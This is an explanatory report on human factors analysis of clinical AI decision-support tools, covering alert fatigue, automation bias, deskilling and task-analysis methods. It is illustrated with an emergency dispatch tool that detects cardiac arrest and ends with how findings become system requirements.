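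Frequent alerts, a low positive predictive value and competing alarms from other devices all worsen alert fatigue. CIEHF cites an independent evaluation of a widely used sepsis model, which was much less accurate than its internal tests had indicated and produced many false alerts. The evaluation assessed the model rather than its users, so it is an inference that these alerts caused fatigue. Karraz and Shahin cite a review of 41 primary care studies in which alert overload and workflow disruption were the most common barriers to using decision support. Such reviews show that clinicians regularly encounter the problem, but not how many correct alerts they miss because of it. To measure this, researchers would have to vary the number of false alerts and count the responses to true ones.

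In the interviews by Darla and colleagues, 10 of the 11 clinicians preferred alerts that let them opt in to the suggested change. But the mock-ups in each pair differed in several ways, including wording, so opting in may not be the only reason for their preference.

### Situation awareness and workload

Situation awareness is a person's up-to-date understanding of what is going on. CIEHF describes three levels using the example of an anaesthetist, who perceives the patient's heart rate and oxygen level, comprehends why they have changed, and projects how the patient will respond to the next dose. Pinsky and colleagues note that heavy workload and fatigue weaken this understanding, and that experience strengthens it because people know where to look in familiar situations.

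A tool can erode situation awareness by taking over a task that kept the person informed. An ambulance call handler who writes down symptoms and puts them in order builds up a picture of the patient. If software transcribes the call and ranks the symptoms, the handler receives a summary without the details behind it and may find it harder to notice errors. An analyst therefore has to ask what people learn from a task as well as what it produces, because even dull record-keeping may give them context for their next decision.

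The tool's data can have gaps too. CIEHF points out that an automatic infusion pump has no information about a drug that a nurse gave by hand and did not record. The nurse knows about the drug and the pump has the latest glucose reading, so safe treatment depends on combining both pieces of information.

CIEHF illustrates the loss of human awareness with a fatal accident in which the safety driver of an Uber test car was using a phone and did not see a pedestrian crossing the road. The accident shows that this loss occurs in real operation, but the driver was a supervisor with little to do, and a single accident cannot show how much awareness people lose when they use an advisory tool. Researchers can measure that loss by freezing a simulation and asking participants what is happening and what they expect next.

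Developers often introduce automation to reduce workload, but it also creates work, because users have to enter data, read and check the output, and deal with the cases the tool cannot process. CIEHF describes how clinics in Thailand adopted a Google Health system that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The system had been about as accurate as specialists in retrospective tests, but in the clinics it rejected many photographs as too poor to assess, including some that human readers could use. Staff retook them several times, patients waited longer, and some received referrals they did not need. Queues also built up when the internet connection slowed down.

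This study observed real clinics, so it reveals problems that a laboratory test would probably miss. It does not give a controlled estimate of the extra work, and clinics with better lighting and faster connections might have had much less trouble. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians spent 519 seconds per case with the language model and 565 without it, a difference that was not significant. An extra source therefore does not always slow people down, although these physicians had no queue of patients.

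An AI tool can create extra work after the decision it supports. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that with AI assistance in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, the inspection takes only nine seconds longer, but doctors remove 39 percent more hyperplastic polyps, often with no benefit in preventing cancer. A time-and-motion study of the examination alone would miss the added laboratory work and the patients' anxiety.

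### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use applies to any part of a task that a tool takes over. CIEHF notes that some nurses became worse at calculating drug doses after hospitals introduced pumps that do the calculation. Evidence from AI tools was scarce until recently, but two colonoscopy studies have now tested the effect in real practice, with different results.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds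 at least one precancerous growth, fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

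| Share of examinations with a detection | Poland, experienced doctors | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With the software | Not in the main comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Afterwards, without it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

In Norway, the software helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting level, so the doctors had neither lost nor gained skill.

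The Polish result has several possible explanations besides loss of skill. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The doctors may have been busier. The paper reports that they performed 795 examinations before the software was introduced and 1,382 afterwards (with and without it), even excluding the first 100 at each centre. The patients also differed in age and sex, though the fall remained after adjustment for both. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so a change in attention seems more likely than the loss of a long-held skill within three months. A doctor who is used to a box appearing around each polyp may search less actively when no box will appear.

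The Norwegian study is prospective and larger, but it does not rule out such a change. This kind of software helps most with very small polyps, and the researchers did not count any under 5 millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, so the loss there may have mainly involved less serious growths. Three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, which makes their results uncertain. Neither study followed doctors through years of routine use.

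Trainees face a different risk, because they might never learn a skill that the tool always supplies. CIEHF asks whether radiologists will become expert if software selects the images they see. However, an early study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who trained with detection software later performed better on quality measures than those who trained without it. The study used past records of only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

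### Handover from tool to person

Bainbridge's takeover problem returns when a tool fails, loses its data or meets a case outside its range. HFES argues that the time available must also let people recover their attention after relying on automation. The condition for a safe handover is:

time available ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

Automation can increase every term on the right. A person who has stopped watching takes longer to notice a problem, one who has lost situation awareness takes longer to understand it, and one who is out of practice decides and acts more slowly. These effects add up when the tool fails, even if each was harmless while the tool was working.

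With an advisory tool, the first term can be the largest, because a failed autopilot usually sounds an alarm, but a prediction service that has gone offline may look like one with nothing to report, as it did to the Copenhagen dispatchers. HFES bases its recommendation on earlier research into automation and reports no experiment of its own, so an analyst has to find the times for a given task.

### Teams, patients and responsibility

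Most of these experiments tested people working alone, but teams make many decisions. CIEHF uses a model of teamwork in which members monitor one another's performance, back one another up and share an understanding of the task. A tool can disrupt this if only one member sees its output. For example, a nurse might see a high risk score and assume that the doctor has seen it too, while the doctor takes the nurse's silence to mean that nothing has changed. The patient then goes untreated, even though both used the tool properly. CIEHF cites experimental research from other fields in which AI seemed to make high-performing teams worse, though this does not show how often it happens in hospitals.

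Patients can also lose human contact. When nurses adjust an infusion by hand, they talk to the patient, notice discomfort and offer company. A pump that adjusts itself saves the nurse a visit, and the hospital may give the nurse other work in that time. The pump would still count as a success in a study of glucose control. CIEHF presents the example as a risk to consider, and a hospital that used the time for longer conversations could see the opposite effect.

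The person who makes a decision usually answers for it. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation has to explain why they did not catch it, and one who overrides a correct recommendation leaves a record of having ignored a warning. Some doctors may follow the tool to protect themselves, and others may avoid opening it. HFES considers it inappropriate to hold users accountable for a system whose limits they often cannot know, and wants developers to be liable for its performance. This position concerns who should bear the blame and does not measure how blame affects decisions. Analysts therefore need to find out what users believe will happen to them if they disagree with the tool and are wrong.

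### Why the effects pull against each other

A change that reduces one effect often increases another. Alert thresholds are the clearest case. A lower threshold catches more true cases but produces more false alarms, and Pinsky and colleagues report that the best balance varies with the use. Human behaviour adds a further step to the calculation:

share of cases acted on = sensitivity × share of true alerts that staff act on

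Suppose a sepsis tool detects 80 percent of cases and staff act on 90 percent of its true alerts, so they respond to 72 percent of cases. Lowering the alert threshold raises detection to 90 percent, but staff become so tired of false alarms that they act on only 70 percent of true alerts, and the share of cases they respond to falls to 63 percent. This calculation uses invented figures and leaves out patients whom staff would identify anyway, but it shows how a more sensitive model can lead to fewer treated patients. Here, the lower threshold helps only if staff still act on more than 80 percent of true alerts.

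Measures against over-reliance have a similar drawback. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* found that warning cues raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points, but half of the recommendations in that trial contained planted errors. General suspicion is useful at that error rate, but may not be when the advice is usually right.

Suppose a doctor and a tool disagree in 100 cases, and in each case one of them is right. A warning reduces the share of wrong advice that the doctor accepts from 60 to 40 percent, and the share of sound advice from 90 to 80 percent. If the tool is wrong in 50 of the cases, the warning prevents ten errors and causes five. If the tool is wrong in only ten, the warning prevents two errors and causes nine. With these invented rates, the warning prevents more errors than it causes only if the tool is wrong in over a third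 of disagreements. A warning that distinguished perfectly between good and bad advice would avoid this trade-off, but the developer could then use the same information to correct the tool.

The users who benefit most from a tool may also be the most vulnerable to its errors. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that this is true of junior readers. Limiting a tool to senior staff would protect juniors from its mistakes but also deny them its help. Regular work without the tool might preserve their skills, but the patients they examined without it would lose its benefit.

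An average acceptance rate does not show which effect dominates, because a user who accepts 80 percent of recommendations may be accepting wrong ones and rejecting right ones. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often do not show when AI is useful to clinicians. An analyst learns more by examining separately how users responded to right and wrong advice, including cases in which the tool gave no alert.

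The effect to look for first depends on the task. False alerts are likely to be the main concern when the condition is rare and the tool interrupts its user, as in emergency dispatch. In mammography, a reader has no quick way to verify a suggestion, which makes automation bias more likely. In colonoscopy, the doctor has to search just as hard on days when the software is off, so loss of skill is a possible concern.

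## What does the analysis cover, and how is it done?

An analyst has to describe the work around a particular tool before judging which of these effects threaten it. One example is the work of an emergency call handler who receives an alert for a suspected cardiac arrest. Researchers have studied this work closely in Copenhagen, where the dispatcher who takes the call also sends the ambulance. The University of York describes a later project to adapt the same company's software for the Welsh ambulance service.

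### A checklist for coverage

In health care, analysts often organise the description with the 2006 Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model. *Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics* explains that SEIPS divides a work system into five parts: person, tasks, technology and tools, organisation, and environment. These parts shape the process of care, which affects patients, staff and the organisation.

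Analysts adapt the headings to their purpose. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* describes SEIPS 101, a simplified version that has only people, environment, tools and tasks as headings and counts the organisation as part of the environment. Preston (2024), in *Bridging the gap*, instead added a heading to separate the AI from other tools when she assessed what Scottish critical care clinicians needed from a tool for managing fluids in sepsis. A separate heading is a useful reminder that the AI may clash with software already in use.

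The checklist below sorts eight items under the five original headings. Entries marked as illustrations are invented.

| SEIPS part | Item | Question | For the call handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Users and others affected | Who sees the output, and who else bears the consequences? | The handler sees it. The caller, the patient, ambulance crews and other waiting patients bear the consequences. |
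| Tasks | The decision and its time limit | What does the person have to decide, and how soon? | Whether to treat the call as a cardiac arrest, within the first minute or two |
| Tasks | Information available without the tool | What does the person already know? | What the caller says about consciousness, breathing and skin colour |
| Tasks | Tasks before and after the decision | What leads up to the decision, and what has to follow for it to help? | Taking over the call from the police, then sending vehicles and giving resuscitation instructions |
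| Technology and tools | Other equipment | What else does the person use, and can it contradict the tool? | A national priority index that recommends a response |
| Environment | Workplace and interruptions | What can the person see and hear, and what breaks their concentration? | Several screens and colleagues' conversations (illustration) |
| Organisation | Staffing, training and incentives | Who is on duty, what have they learned, and what do managers reward? | Nurses and paramedics with six weeks' training, and managers who want short calls (illustration) |
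| All five | Abnormal conditions | What happens when the tool fails or the case is unusual? | The server goes down, or the caller hangs up |

Sujan and colleagues' protocol for the Welsh project cites evidence that each minute of delay before defibrillation cuts the chance of survival by 10 percent.

The caller is easy to overlook because they never see the screen. In the trial by Blomberg and colleagues, 300 of the 654 callers in the main comparison were alone and had to hold the phone, describe the patient and start compressions themselves. About a quarter of the callers worked in health care, which can change how a dispatcher questions them.

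SEIPS has no separate heading for abnormal conditions, so the analyst can go through the other seven questions again, assuming the tool has failed. For example, can the handler see that it has failed, and has anyone practised without it recently?

*Modeling anesthesia medication delivery using the SEIPS 101 tools* found the tools relatively easy to use. The resulting maps showed that giving drugs typically involved six to eight staff for every two patients. Such an inventory helps analysts avoid omissions, but it doesn't show which factor causes the most harm.

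### When each step belongs and who takes part

The work has seven steps, although analysts often go back to an earlier one when they learn something new. This example timetable is for a tool that a developer is building from scratch.

| Step | When | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Set the boundary | Before anyone commits to building a tool | Call handlers, the manager who wants the tool, a developer |
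| Observe and interview | Before the developer writes the specification | Handlers from every shift, ambulance crews, trainers, IT staff |
| Model the present work | Straight after the first observations | The analyst, with handlers to correct the drafts |
| Model the work with the tool | While the design is still on paper | Handlers and interface designers |
| Search for errors and conflicts | At the first paper design, then at each prototype | Handlers, designers, a safety specialist |
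| Rank them | Before the developer fixes the design | Handlers and the person who can accept a risk for the service |
| Record assumptions | From the first day until the tool is withdrawn | A named owner |

Getting access to clinical areas and data can delay the whole analysis. *Work Systems Analysis of Emergency Nurse Patient Flow Management* lists policies that keep human factors experts out of clinical areas as one of the barriers to human factors work in emergency medicine. *Information governance as a socio-technical process*, which draws on the Welsh project, describes the rules for sharing data for safety work as complex and still changing. An analyst who needs recordings of emergency calls should apply for them at the start.

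### Setting the boundary

The analyst first asks whether the problem needs a decision-support tool. *Development of a Human Factors–Based Guideline* (Awad, Loveday and colleagues, 2024) puts this question at the start of a guideline for hospitals in New South Wales. Thirty people tried that part of the guideline in a workshop, using cases about blood products and children's prescriptions. Ten of the 11 who answered a question about its usefulness found it useful, and participants particularly valued its attention to problems that do not need decision support. The workshop tested whether people liked the guideline, not whether it leads to better tools.

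Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021) reviewed 32 studies in *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* and found that dispatchers sometimes miss a cardiac arrest because they never ask about breathing. Simulation training improved recognition. If a service finds that its handlers often leave out the question, it could try a simpler remedy, such as training or a change to the protocol, before buying software.

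The analyst then decides where the study starts and stops. A study that stopped when the dispatcher recognised the arrest would leave out whether the caller received resuscitation instructions. In Copenhagen, dispatchers recognised 600 of the 654 arrests in the main comparison but gave instructions in only 414 calls, so at least 186 recognised arrests went without them. Lack of access to the patient explains little of this gap, since it affected only 25 of the 654 calls. Some callers may have started compressions unprompted. Even so, a tool that only improved recognition would not remove whatever else was preventing dispatchers from giving instructions.

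Another later task is alerting trained volunteers near the patient. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*, reports that dispatchers in Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, did this in only 57 percent of eligible cases. It therefore makes sense to analyze the call handler's work from when the call is transferred until the ambulance crew arrives.

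### Observing and interviewing

Recordings of past calls are a good place to start, because they show work-as-done without disturbing anyone. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) analysed 21 calls to the Copenhagen centre from December 2012. Dispatchers had recognised the arrest in 8 and missed it in 13. They were supposed to follow a fixed sequence of questions about consciousness and breathing, but tended to abandon it when the caller said the patient was breathing, was not at the scene, or was a health professional.

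In one call, a nursing home worker described a resident as "fairly unconscious" and said his breathing kept stopping. The dispatcher sent the highest-priority response but hung up without giving resuscitation instructions. Dispatchers often had to find out about the patient, instruct the caller and calm them down all at once. A sample of 21 calls can reveal patterns like these, but not how common they are.

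The analyst also has to sit in the control room, including at night and during busy periods, because a sound recording can't show where the handler was looking. The checklist's headings can serve as an observation sheet. *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions?* used SEIPS in this way to observe clinicians in intensive care.

Analysts use interviews to explain what they have observed. For the Welsh project, Sujan and colleagues planned 15 to 20 interviews with call centre operators, paramedics, managers, IT staff, risk managers and educators, among others. The topics included training, how much autonomy the AI should have, and how to investigate incidents that involve it. Analysts should also choose varied participants. For *All sorts of colours of emotions*, a study of barriers to resuscitation, researchers selected 30 of 64 volunteers from seven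 British control centres, choosing people who differed in age, experience and confidence. Their experiences were so consistent that the researchers saw no need for more interviews.

Staff will describe workarounds only if they feel safe doing so. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, by one of the researchers on the infusion pump study, reports that the nurses who gave drugs before a prescription were uncomfortable telling management because they expected managers to clamp down on the practice. The nurses also said the formal system could never include it, although the researchers had thought of a way it could. Analysts should therefore agree before the interviews who will see the findings and in what form, or they may hear only the official procedure.

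Cognitive task analysis is a group of interview and observation techniques for finding out how people notice, judge and decide. In a common version, the critical decision method, the interviewer asks an experienced person to recall a difficult case and goes through it with them several times. On the first pass they establish what happened, and on the next they build a timeline. The interviewer then asks what the person noticed at each decision, what they expected to happen, what else they considered, and what a beginner might have missed.

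The call handler's central decision is whether to believe a caller who says the patient is breathing. In the first minutes of a cardiac arrest, a patient may gasp irregularly, which is known as agonal breathing and is easily mistaken by callers for normal breathing. Kirby and colleagues report that dispatchers generally trust the caller's description until it proves wrong, but some have personal techniques for spotting abnormal breathing. A cognitive task analysis would aim to identify these techniques, which the official protocol may not include.

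The main weakness of this method is that it depends on people's memory and their ability to explain themselves. Experts may not know which cues they use, or may make the case sound tidier than it was. The analyst should check their accounts against recordings.

### Modelling the present work

Hierarchical task analysis turns the observations into an ordered description. The analyst starts with the overall goal, divides it into smaller tasks, and writes a plan that states their order and conditions. The division stops when more detail would no longer affect the design. A short version for the call handler might look like this:

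| Step | Task |
|---|---|
| 0 | Handle a call about a possible cardiac arrest |
| 1 | Take over the call from the police |
| 2 | Ask what has happened |
| 3 | Assess the patient |
| 3.1 | Ask whether the patient is conscious |
| 3.2 | Ask whether and how the patient is breathing |
| 3.3 | Decide whether to suspect cardiac arrest |
| 4 | Respond to a suspected arrest |
| 4.1 | Send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle |
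| 4.2 | Tell the caller how to give chest compressions |
| 4.3 | Direct the caller to the nearest defibrillator |
| 5 | Stay on the line until the crew arrives (illustration) |

The plan is to do steps 1 to 3 in order, go on to steps 4 and 5 if an arrest seems likely, and return to step 3 if the caller reports a change. The tasks in steps 1 to 4 come from the two Copenhagen studies, but the numbering and the plan are illustrative.

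A breakdown like this gives everyone the same list of tasks to discuss, and handlers can quickly point out what is missing. But it makes a call look more orderly than it is. Calming the caller has no step of its own because it happens throughout, and the table doesn't show why a dispatcher might skip step 3.2.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is better at showing how tasks affect one another. The analyst describes each activity as a function with six aspects, as *Navigating complexity of the medication management system within the home setting* explains. The right-hand column gives illustrations that draw on Alfsen and colleagues' findings.

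| Aspect | Meaning | For "assess the patient's breathing" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | The caller says that the patient has collapsed |
| Output | What it produces | A judgement that breathing is normal, abnormal or absent |
| Precondition | What must be true first | Someone on the line can see the patient |
| Resource | What it uses | The caller's attention and the handler's knowledge |
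| Control | What guides it | The dispatch protocol |
| Time | Which time limits affect it | The few minutes in which resuscitation can still work |

The output of one function becomes an input, or another aspect, of the next. The analyst records how each output normally varies, for example by being late or vague, and traces the effects through the map. The problems that Alfsen and colleagues found fit these aspects well. A caller who is somewhere else does not meet the precondition, a distressed caller is a weaker resource, and a friendly conversation between professionals weakens the control. Each problem might be manageable alone, but a call that combines two of them could go badly wrong without anyone making an obvious mistake.

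Analysts also use FRAM to mark the boundary of a study. *Paediatric mass casualty response through the lens of Functional Resonance Analytical Methodology* treats managing the emergency at the scene as a "background function", which triggers the hospital's response but lies outside the study. In an analysis of the call handler's work, the police operator's work would be a background function.

A drawback of FRAM is that its maps can become large. *A new approach to identifying safety measures across transfers of care* used documents, observations and interviews to map insulin treatment as patients moved between services. The researchers identified 59 functions, then added two more based on incident data. *Beyond Resource Expansion*, which applies FRAM to hospitals in a crisis, notes that the six aspects of each function are hard to quantify. A standard FRAM map can show how a failure might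 develop, but not how likely that failure is.

### Modelling the work with the tool

The analyst next adds the tool to the model. Human Reliability, a consultancy, recommends extending the task analysis to show which steps belong to people, which belong to the software, and where information passes between them. For the call handler, the alert adds a sixth task that runs alongside steps 2 to 5:

| Step | Who | Task |
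|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Software | Recalculate the probability of an arrest every second |
| 6.2 | Software | Show an alert if the probability passes the threshold |
| 6.3 | Handler | Notice the alert |
| 6.4 | Handler | Compare it with what the caller has said |
| 6.5 | Handler | Accept the alert and go to step 4, or ignore it |

The software steps and the final choice come from the Copenhagen trial, and steps 6.3 and 6.4 are inferences about what the handler has to do in between. The table shows that an alert meant to help the handler also gives them three more things to do, possibly while they are trying to calm a frightened caller.

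It also shows that the published protocol describes accepting or ignoring the alert but not asking another question before deciding, which a careful dispatcher might well want to do.

FRAM can reveal a feedback loop that an analyst could easily miss in a task breakdown, where the dispatcher's questions and the software's calculation are in separate branches. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, the Copenhagen software analyses both the dispatcher's questions and the caller's answers, so what the dispatcher asks affects its input. Suppose a dispatcher sees no alert, feels reassured and asks fewer questions about breathing. The software then receives fewer useful words and becomes less likely to raise an alert, and the continued absence of an alert reassures the dispatcher further. This loop is an illustration, as the trial did not test for it.

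### Searching for errors and conflicts

David Embrey presented the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) in 1986 at a conference on human factors in nuclear power. The analyst works through the task breakdown and classifies each of the lowest-level steps as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection. Each class has a list of typical errors, such as omitting a check, leaving it incomplete or doing it at the wrong time.

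The analyst keeps the errors that could credibly happen in this setting. For each one, they record the consequence and whether a later step offers a chance of recovery. They also note the performance-influencing factors, which are the conditions that make the error more or less likely, such as time pressure, training or screen layout. Four rows for the call handler might be:

| Step and error type | Error | Consequence | Recovery | Performance-influencing factors |
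|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3, check omitted | The handler does not see the alert | The alert has no effect, and compressions may start late | The alert stays on screen until the handler responds | Distressed caller, crowded screen |
| 6.4, check incomplete | The handler dismisses the alert because the caller reports breathing | The patient is gasping and gets no compressions | The handler asks about chest movement, or the caller reports a change | Many past false alerts, confident caller, little training on gasping |
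| 3.2, check omitted | The handler cuts the questions short because the tool is silent | The handler misses an arrest that the tool also missed | The protocol requires an answer before the call can end | Trust in the tool, no sign that the server is down |
| 6.5, wrong selection | The handler accepts a false alert without checking | Vehicles go to a patient who does not need them | Further questions reveal the mistake, and the handler recalls the vehicles | Fear of blame, no option to ask more first |

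All four rows are illustrations, but the second has the best support. Alfsen and colleagues observed dispatchers abandoning the arrest questions when a caller reported breathing, and many of the studies reviewed by Kirby and colleagues attributed missed arrests to unclear or misread breathing. In one of those studies, callers also gave contradictory information about consciousness in 54 percent of missed arrests. However, the Copenhagen recordings date from nearly six years before the trial, so they cannot show whether an alert would have changed the dispatcher's mind.

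SHERPA is thorough, and designers can act on its results because each error belongs to a particular step. It is less good at finding problems that arise when several steps each go slightly wrong, and it can't find errors in steps missing from the task breakdown. The results also depend on the judgement of the people taking part, so at least one of them should regularly do the job being analysed.

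Human Reliability suggests extending the method to cover failures of the AI, failures in how people and AI interact, and flaws in the design of the whole system. It also proposes new performance-influencing factors, such as how rarely the person has to intervene and whether staff can discuss workarounds openly. These suggestions are sensible, but they come from a short article by a firm that offers such analyses, and the article reports no test of whether the extended method finds more problems.

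Some problems are conflicts between goals rather than errors. A handler may see an alert on one screen and a lower-priority recommendation from the national index on another, and can't follow both. A manager may want shorter calls while the safety team wants more questions about breathing. SHERPA has no column for these conflicts, so the analyst should list them separately and name someone with the authority to settle them. Some teams also use STPA at this stage to look for unsafe instructions from people or software.

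### Ranking the findings and recording assumptions

An analysis can produce more findings than a developer can address, so the team can rank them by how serious the harm would be, how often the error is likely to occur, and how likely someone is to catch it in time. Ratings of high, medium and low are usually enough. Multiplying scores from 1 to 10 still relies on judgement, and it can rank a frequent minor problem above a rare fatal one.

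Existing data can improve the estimate of frequency. Multiplying the share of calls that the Copenhagen software processed by its sensitivity gives the approximate share of arrests that it flagged:

0.747 × 0.850 ≈ 63 percent of all arrests

Even if the centre had displayed every alert, none would have appeared in more than a third of arrests. The third row of the SHERPA table, in which a handler stops asking questions because no alert has appeared, therefore ranks near the top of the list, though a better server would lower its rank.

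The second row also ranks high, because the harm is severe and the underlying behaviour is well documented. The false alert in the fourth row would give handlers many more opportunities for error but would usually do less harm. Nobody knows how often handlers would fail to see an alert, so the team should mark the first row as uncertain and test it in a simulation.

Every model and ranking depends on assumptions. The team should write each one down with its source, a way to check it, and what would have to change if it were false. Three examples for the call handler are:

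- The software understands the caller. Sujan and colleagues warn that few cardiac arrest calls in Wales are in Welsh, which may leave the developer with too little data to train the system.
- The handler knows whether the software is running. This was not true in Copenhagen unless an alert appeared.
- The alert arrives before the handler has decided. This was true on average in Copenhagen, but an average can hide calls in which the alert came too late to help.

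Assumptions go out of date as staff, software and procedures change, so the named owner has to review the list before launch and after each major change.

### What a small team can do

A team without a human factors specialist can still do a useful analysis with the simplified method in SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), which comes from a European aviation project. The method has three phases, all built on hierarchical task analysis: model the existing system, decide how to divide the work between people and automation, and assess the proposed design for risks. It aims to achieve "80% of the results for 20% of the cost", though this is a goal rather than a measured result. SafeTeam recommends more complete methods for organisations with the necessary expertise. The method mainly suits changes to an existing system, so a team designing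 something entirely new may have to adapt it.

As an illustration, two people with a month to study the call handler's work might listen to 20 recorded calls, including missed arrests, and observe two day shifts and a night shift. They would also interview six handlers and one person each from training, IT and the ambulance crews. They would then complete the checklist, draw a one-page task breakdown, and apply SHERPA only to the steps that involve the alert or depend on it. Two handlers would check the results, and the team would try the four or five worst errors on a paper mock-up.

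A small team can replace a full FRAM map with a sketch of the few functions that exchange information with the tool. It should still consult the handlers rather than managers who used to do the job, because managers may describe the work as they remember it. If the tool could contribute to a death, as this one could, the team should also pay a specialist to review its analysis before the developer finalizes the design.

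## How do the findings become system requirements?

An analyst's finding describes something about the work, and an engineer can't build from that alone. The team has to decide what harm could follow, what must hold to prevent it, what someone has to provide, and how to check that it works. One finding from Copenhagen leads to this chain:

| Link | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | What happens in the work | When no alert appears, the dispatcher can't tell whether the software is running |
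| Hazard | A state that can lead to harm | The dispatcher assumes that the software has checked a call when it has not |
| Constraint | What must always hold | The dispatcher knows whether the software is analysing the current call |
| Requirement | What someone has to provide | The call screen shows a "not monitoring" sign within 5 seconds of a failure |
| Test | How to check it | A tester disconnects the server during simulated calls, times the sign and asks dispatchers whether the software was running |

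Only the finding comes from the trial. The other entries are illustrations, including the 5 seconds.

The team records every link because designs change. If a designer later wants to remove the sign to free space on a crowded screen, the record shows which hazard would return, so the designer can look for another way to control it, such as a sound. If the service installs a backup server, the team can find the requirements that depended on the old one. The team can also use the record to find hazards that no requirement controls, and requirements that no finding supports and that may be somebody's preference.

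### Deciding who does what

The team's first design decision is how to divide the work between people and software, known as function allocation. Fitts's list did this by comparing what each does best. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, notes that the list left most pattern recognition and interpretation of noisy data to people, and that the division has since become less clear. For example, detecting a cardiac arrest from a panicked phone call would once clearly have been a task for people.

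Updating the list would not solve the problem. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* criticises focusing narrowly on technology and contrasting people with AI. This contrast may show which is better at a task, but not what each needs from the other or what happens when they disagree.

Some needs don't require AI. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. The perfusionists wanted reminders, prioritised alerts and one display for information scattered across several monitors. Seelam and colleagues point out that conventional software could provide all of these. AI would be more relevant if the advice had to adapt to continuously changing patient data.

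If a tool is justified, the team has to specify who decides. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses six categories, which run from machine learning support to a system that people cannot override. Besides the category, the requirement has to state what the software does when nobody responds, because two tools that leave a person in charge can treat inaction differently. Kirwan describes a prototype for airport control towers that suggests changes to the order of landings and take-offs. The controller can veto a change, but the software carries it out if the controller does nothing, so a busy controller could approve a change without having read it. When a Copenhagen dispatcher ignored an alert, nothing happened, so a busy dispatcher could miss a correct warning.

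The requirements also have to cover disagreement between the dispatcher and the tool. The trial report from Copenhagen describes dispatchers accepting or ignoring an alert, but *To explain or not to explain?* describes a step in between, in which the dispatcher asks the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing before deciding. This is sensible because new evidence can settle the disagreement, but a caller who mistook gasping for breathing the first time may well do so again. A better requirement might have the dispatcher check breathing in a different way, for example by telling the caller to say "now" each time the patient's chest rises.

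### Should a person stay in the decision?

If a model does better alone than with a person, keeping the person involved may lead to more deaths. *To explain or not to explain?* raises this possibility for the Copenhagen dispatchers. The meta-analyses of human-AI pairs give some support to this objection to keeping the person involved, since pairs did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better than the person. Appealing to the general value of human oversight doesn't answer the objection.

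The Copenhagen figures support removal less than they first appear to. The model was more sensitive than the dispatchers, but it raised more than six times as many false alarms. Because of server failures, it flagged only about 63 percent of all arrests. If dispatchers kept up their usual rate of 77.5 percent during the failures, the model alone on those servers would have found fewer arrests than they did.

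Better servers would remove that disadvantage, but any software can fail, and someone then has to take over. Kirwan asks whether enough skilled people remain to recover from the failure. Their skill is hard to guarantee if they no longer practise. A service that removed people from the decision would need to pay for regular practice or accept worse care during failures.

Rare cases are another reason to keep a person involved in decisions. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI safety scenario interpretation of medical images* (2025) explains that developers train and test imaging tools to detect specific findings in defined populations and settings. Good average accuracy is weak evidence of how a tool will perform on a case outside that range. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that deep learning systems can be wrong with high confidence, and that a dispatcher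 who sees only an alert cannot identify such an error. It recommends that software which cannot follow a caller's dialect should notify the dispatcher and make no prediction. A person can protect patients in rare cases only if they recognise them, so the system must help them do so.

Accountability is a weaker reason to keep a person in the decision. Kirwan argues that only people can bear responsibility, but warns that pilots, like doctors, could be questioned in court either for following faulty advice or for rejecting sound advice. European aviation law favours learning from honest mistakes over punishing them, but there is little precedent for cases involving AI. Keeping a person in the decision just to take the blame doesn't help patients or passengers. Anyone held accountable for a decision needs enough information, time and authority to decide differently from the tool.

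The objection is strongest for a narrow step with a measurable outcome, where developers have tested the model on the full range of cases and the organisation has rehearsed what to do when the model fails. Even then, software can take over one step and leave the rest of the job to a person. It could put the nearest ambulance on standby as soon as it detects a possible cardiac arrest, while the call handler keeps asking questions and decides whether to send the ambulance. A false alarm would then use far fewer resources than a full emergency response.

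### From a hazard to an element on the screen

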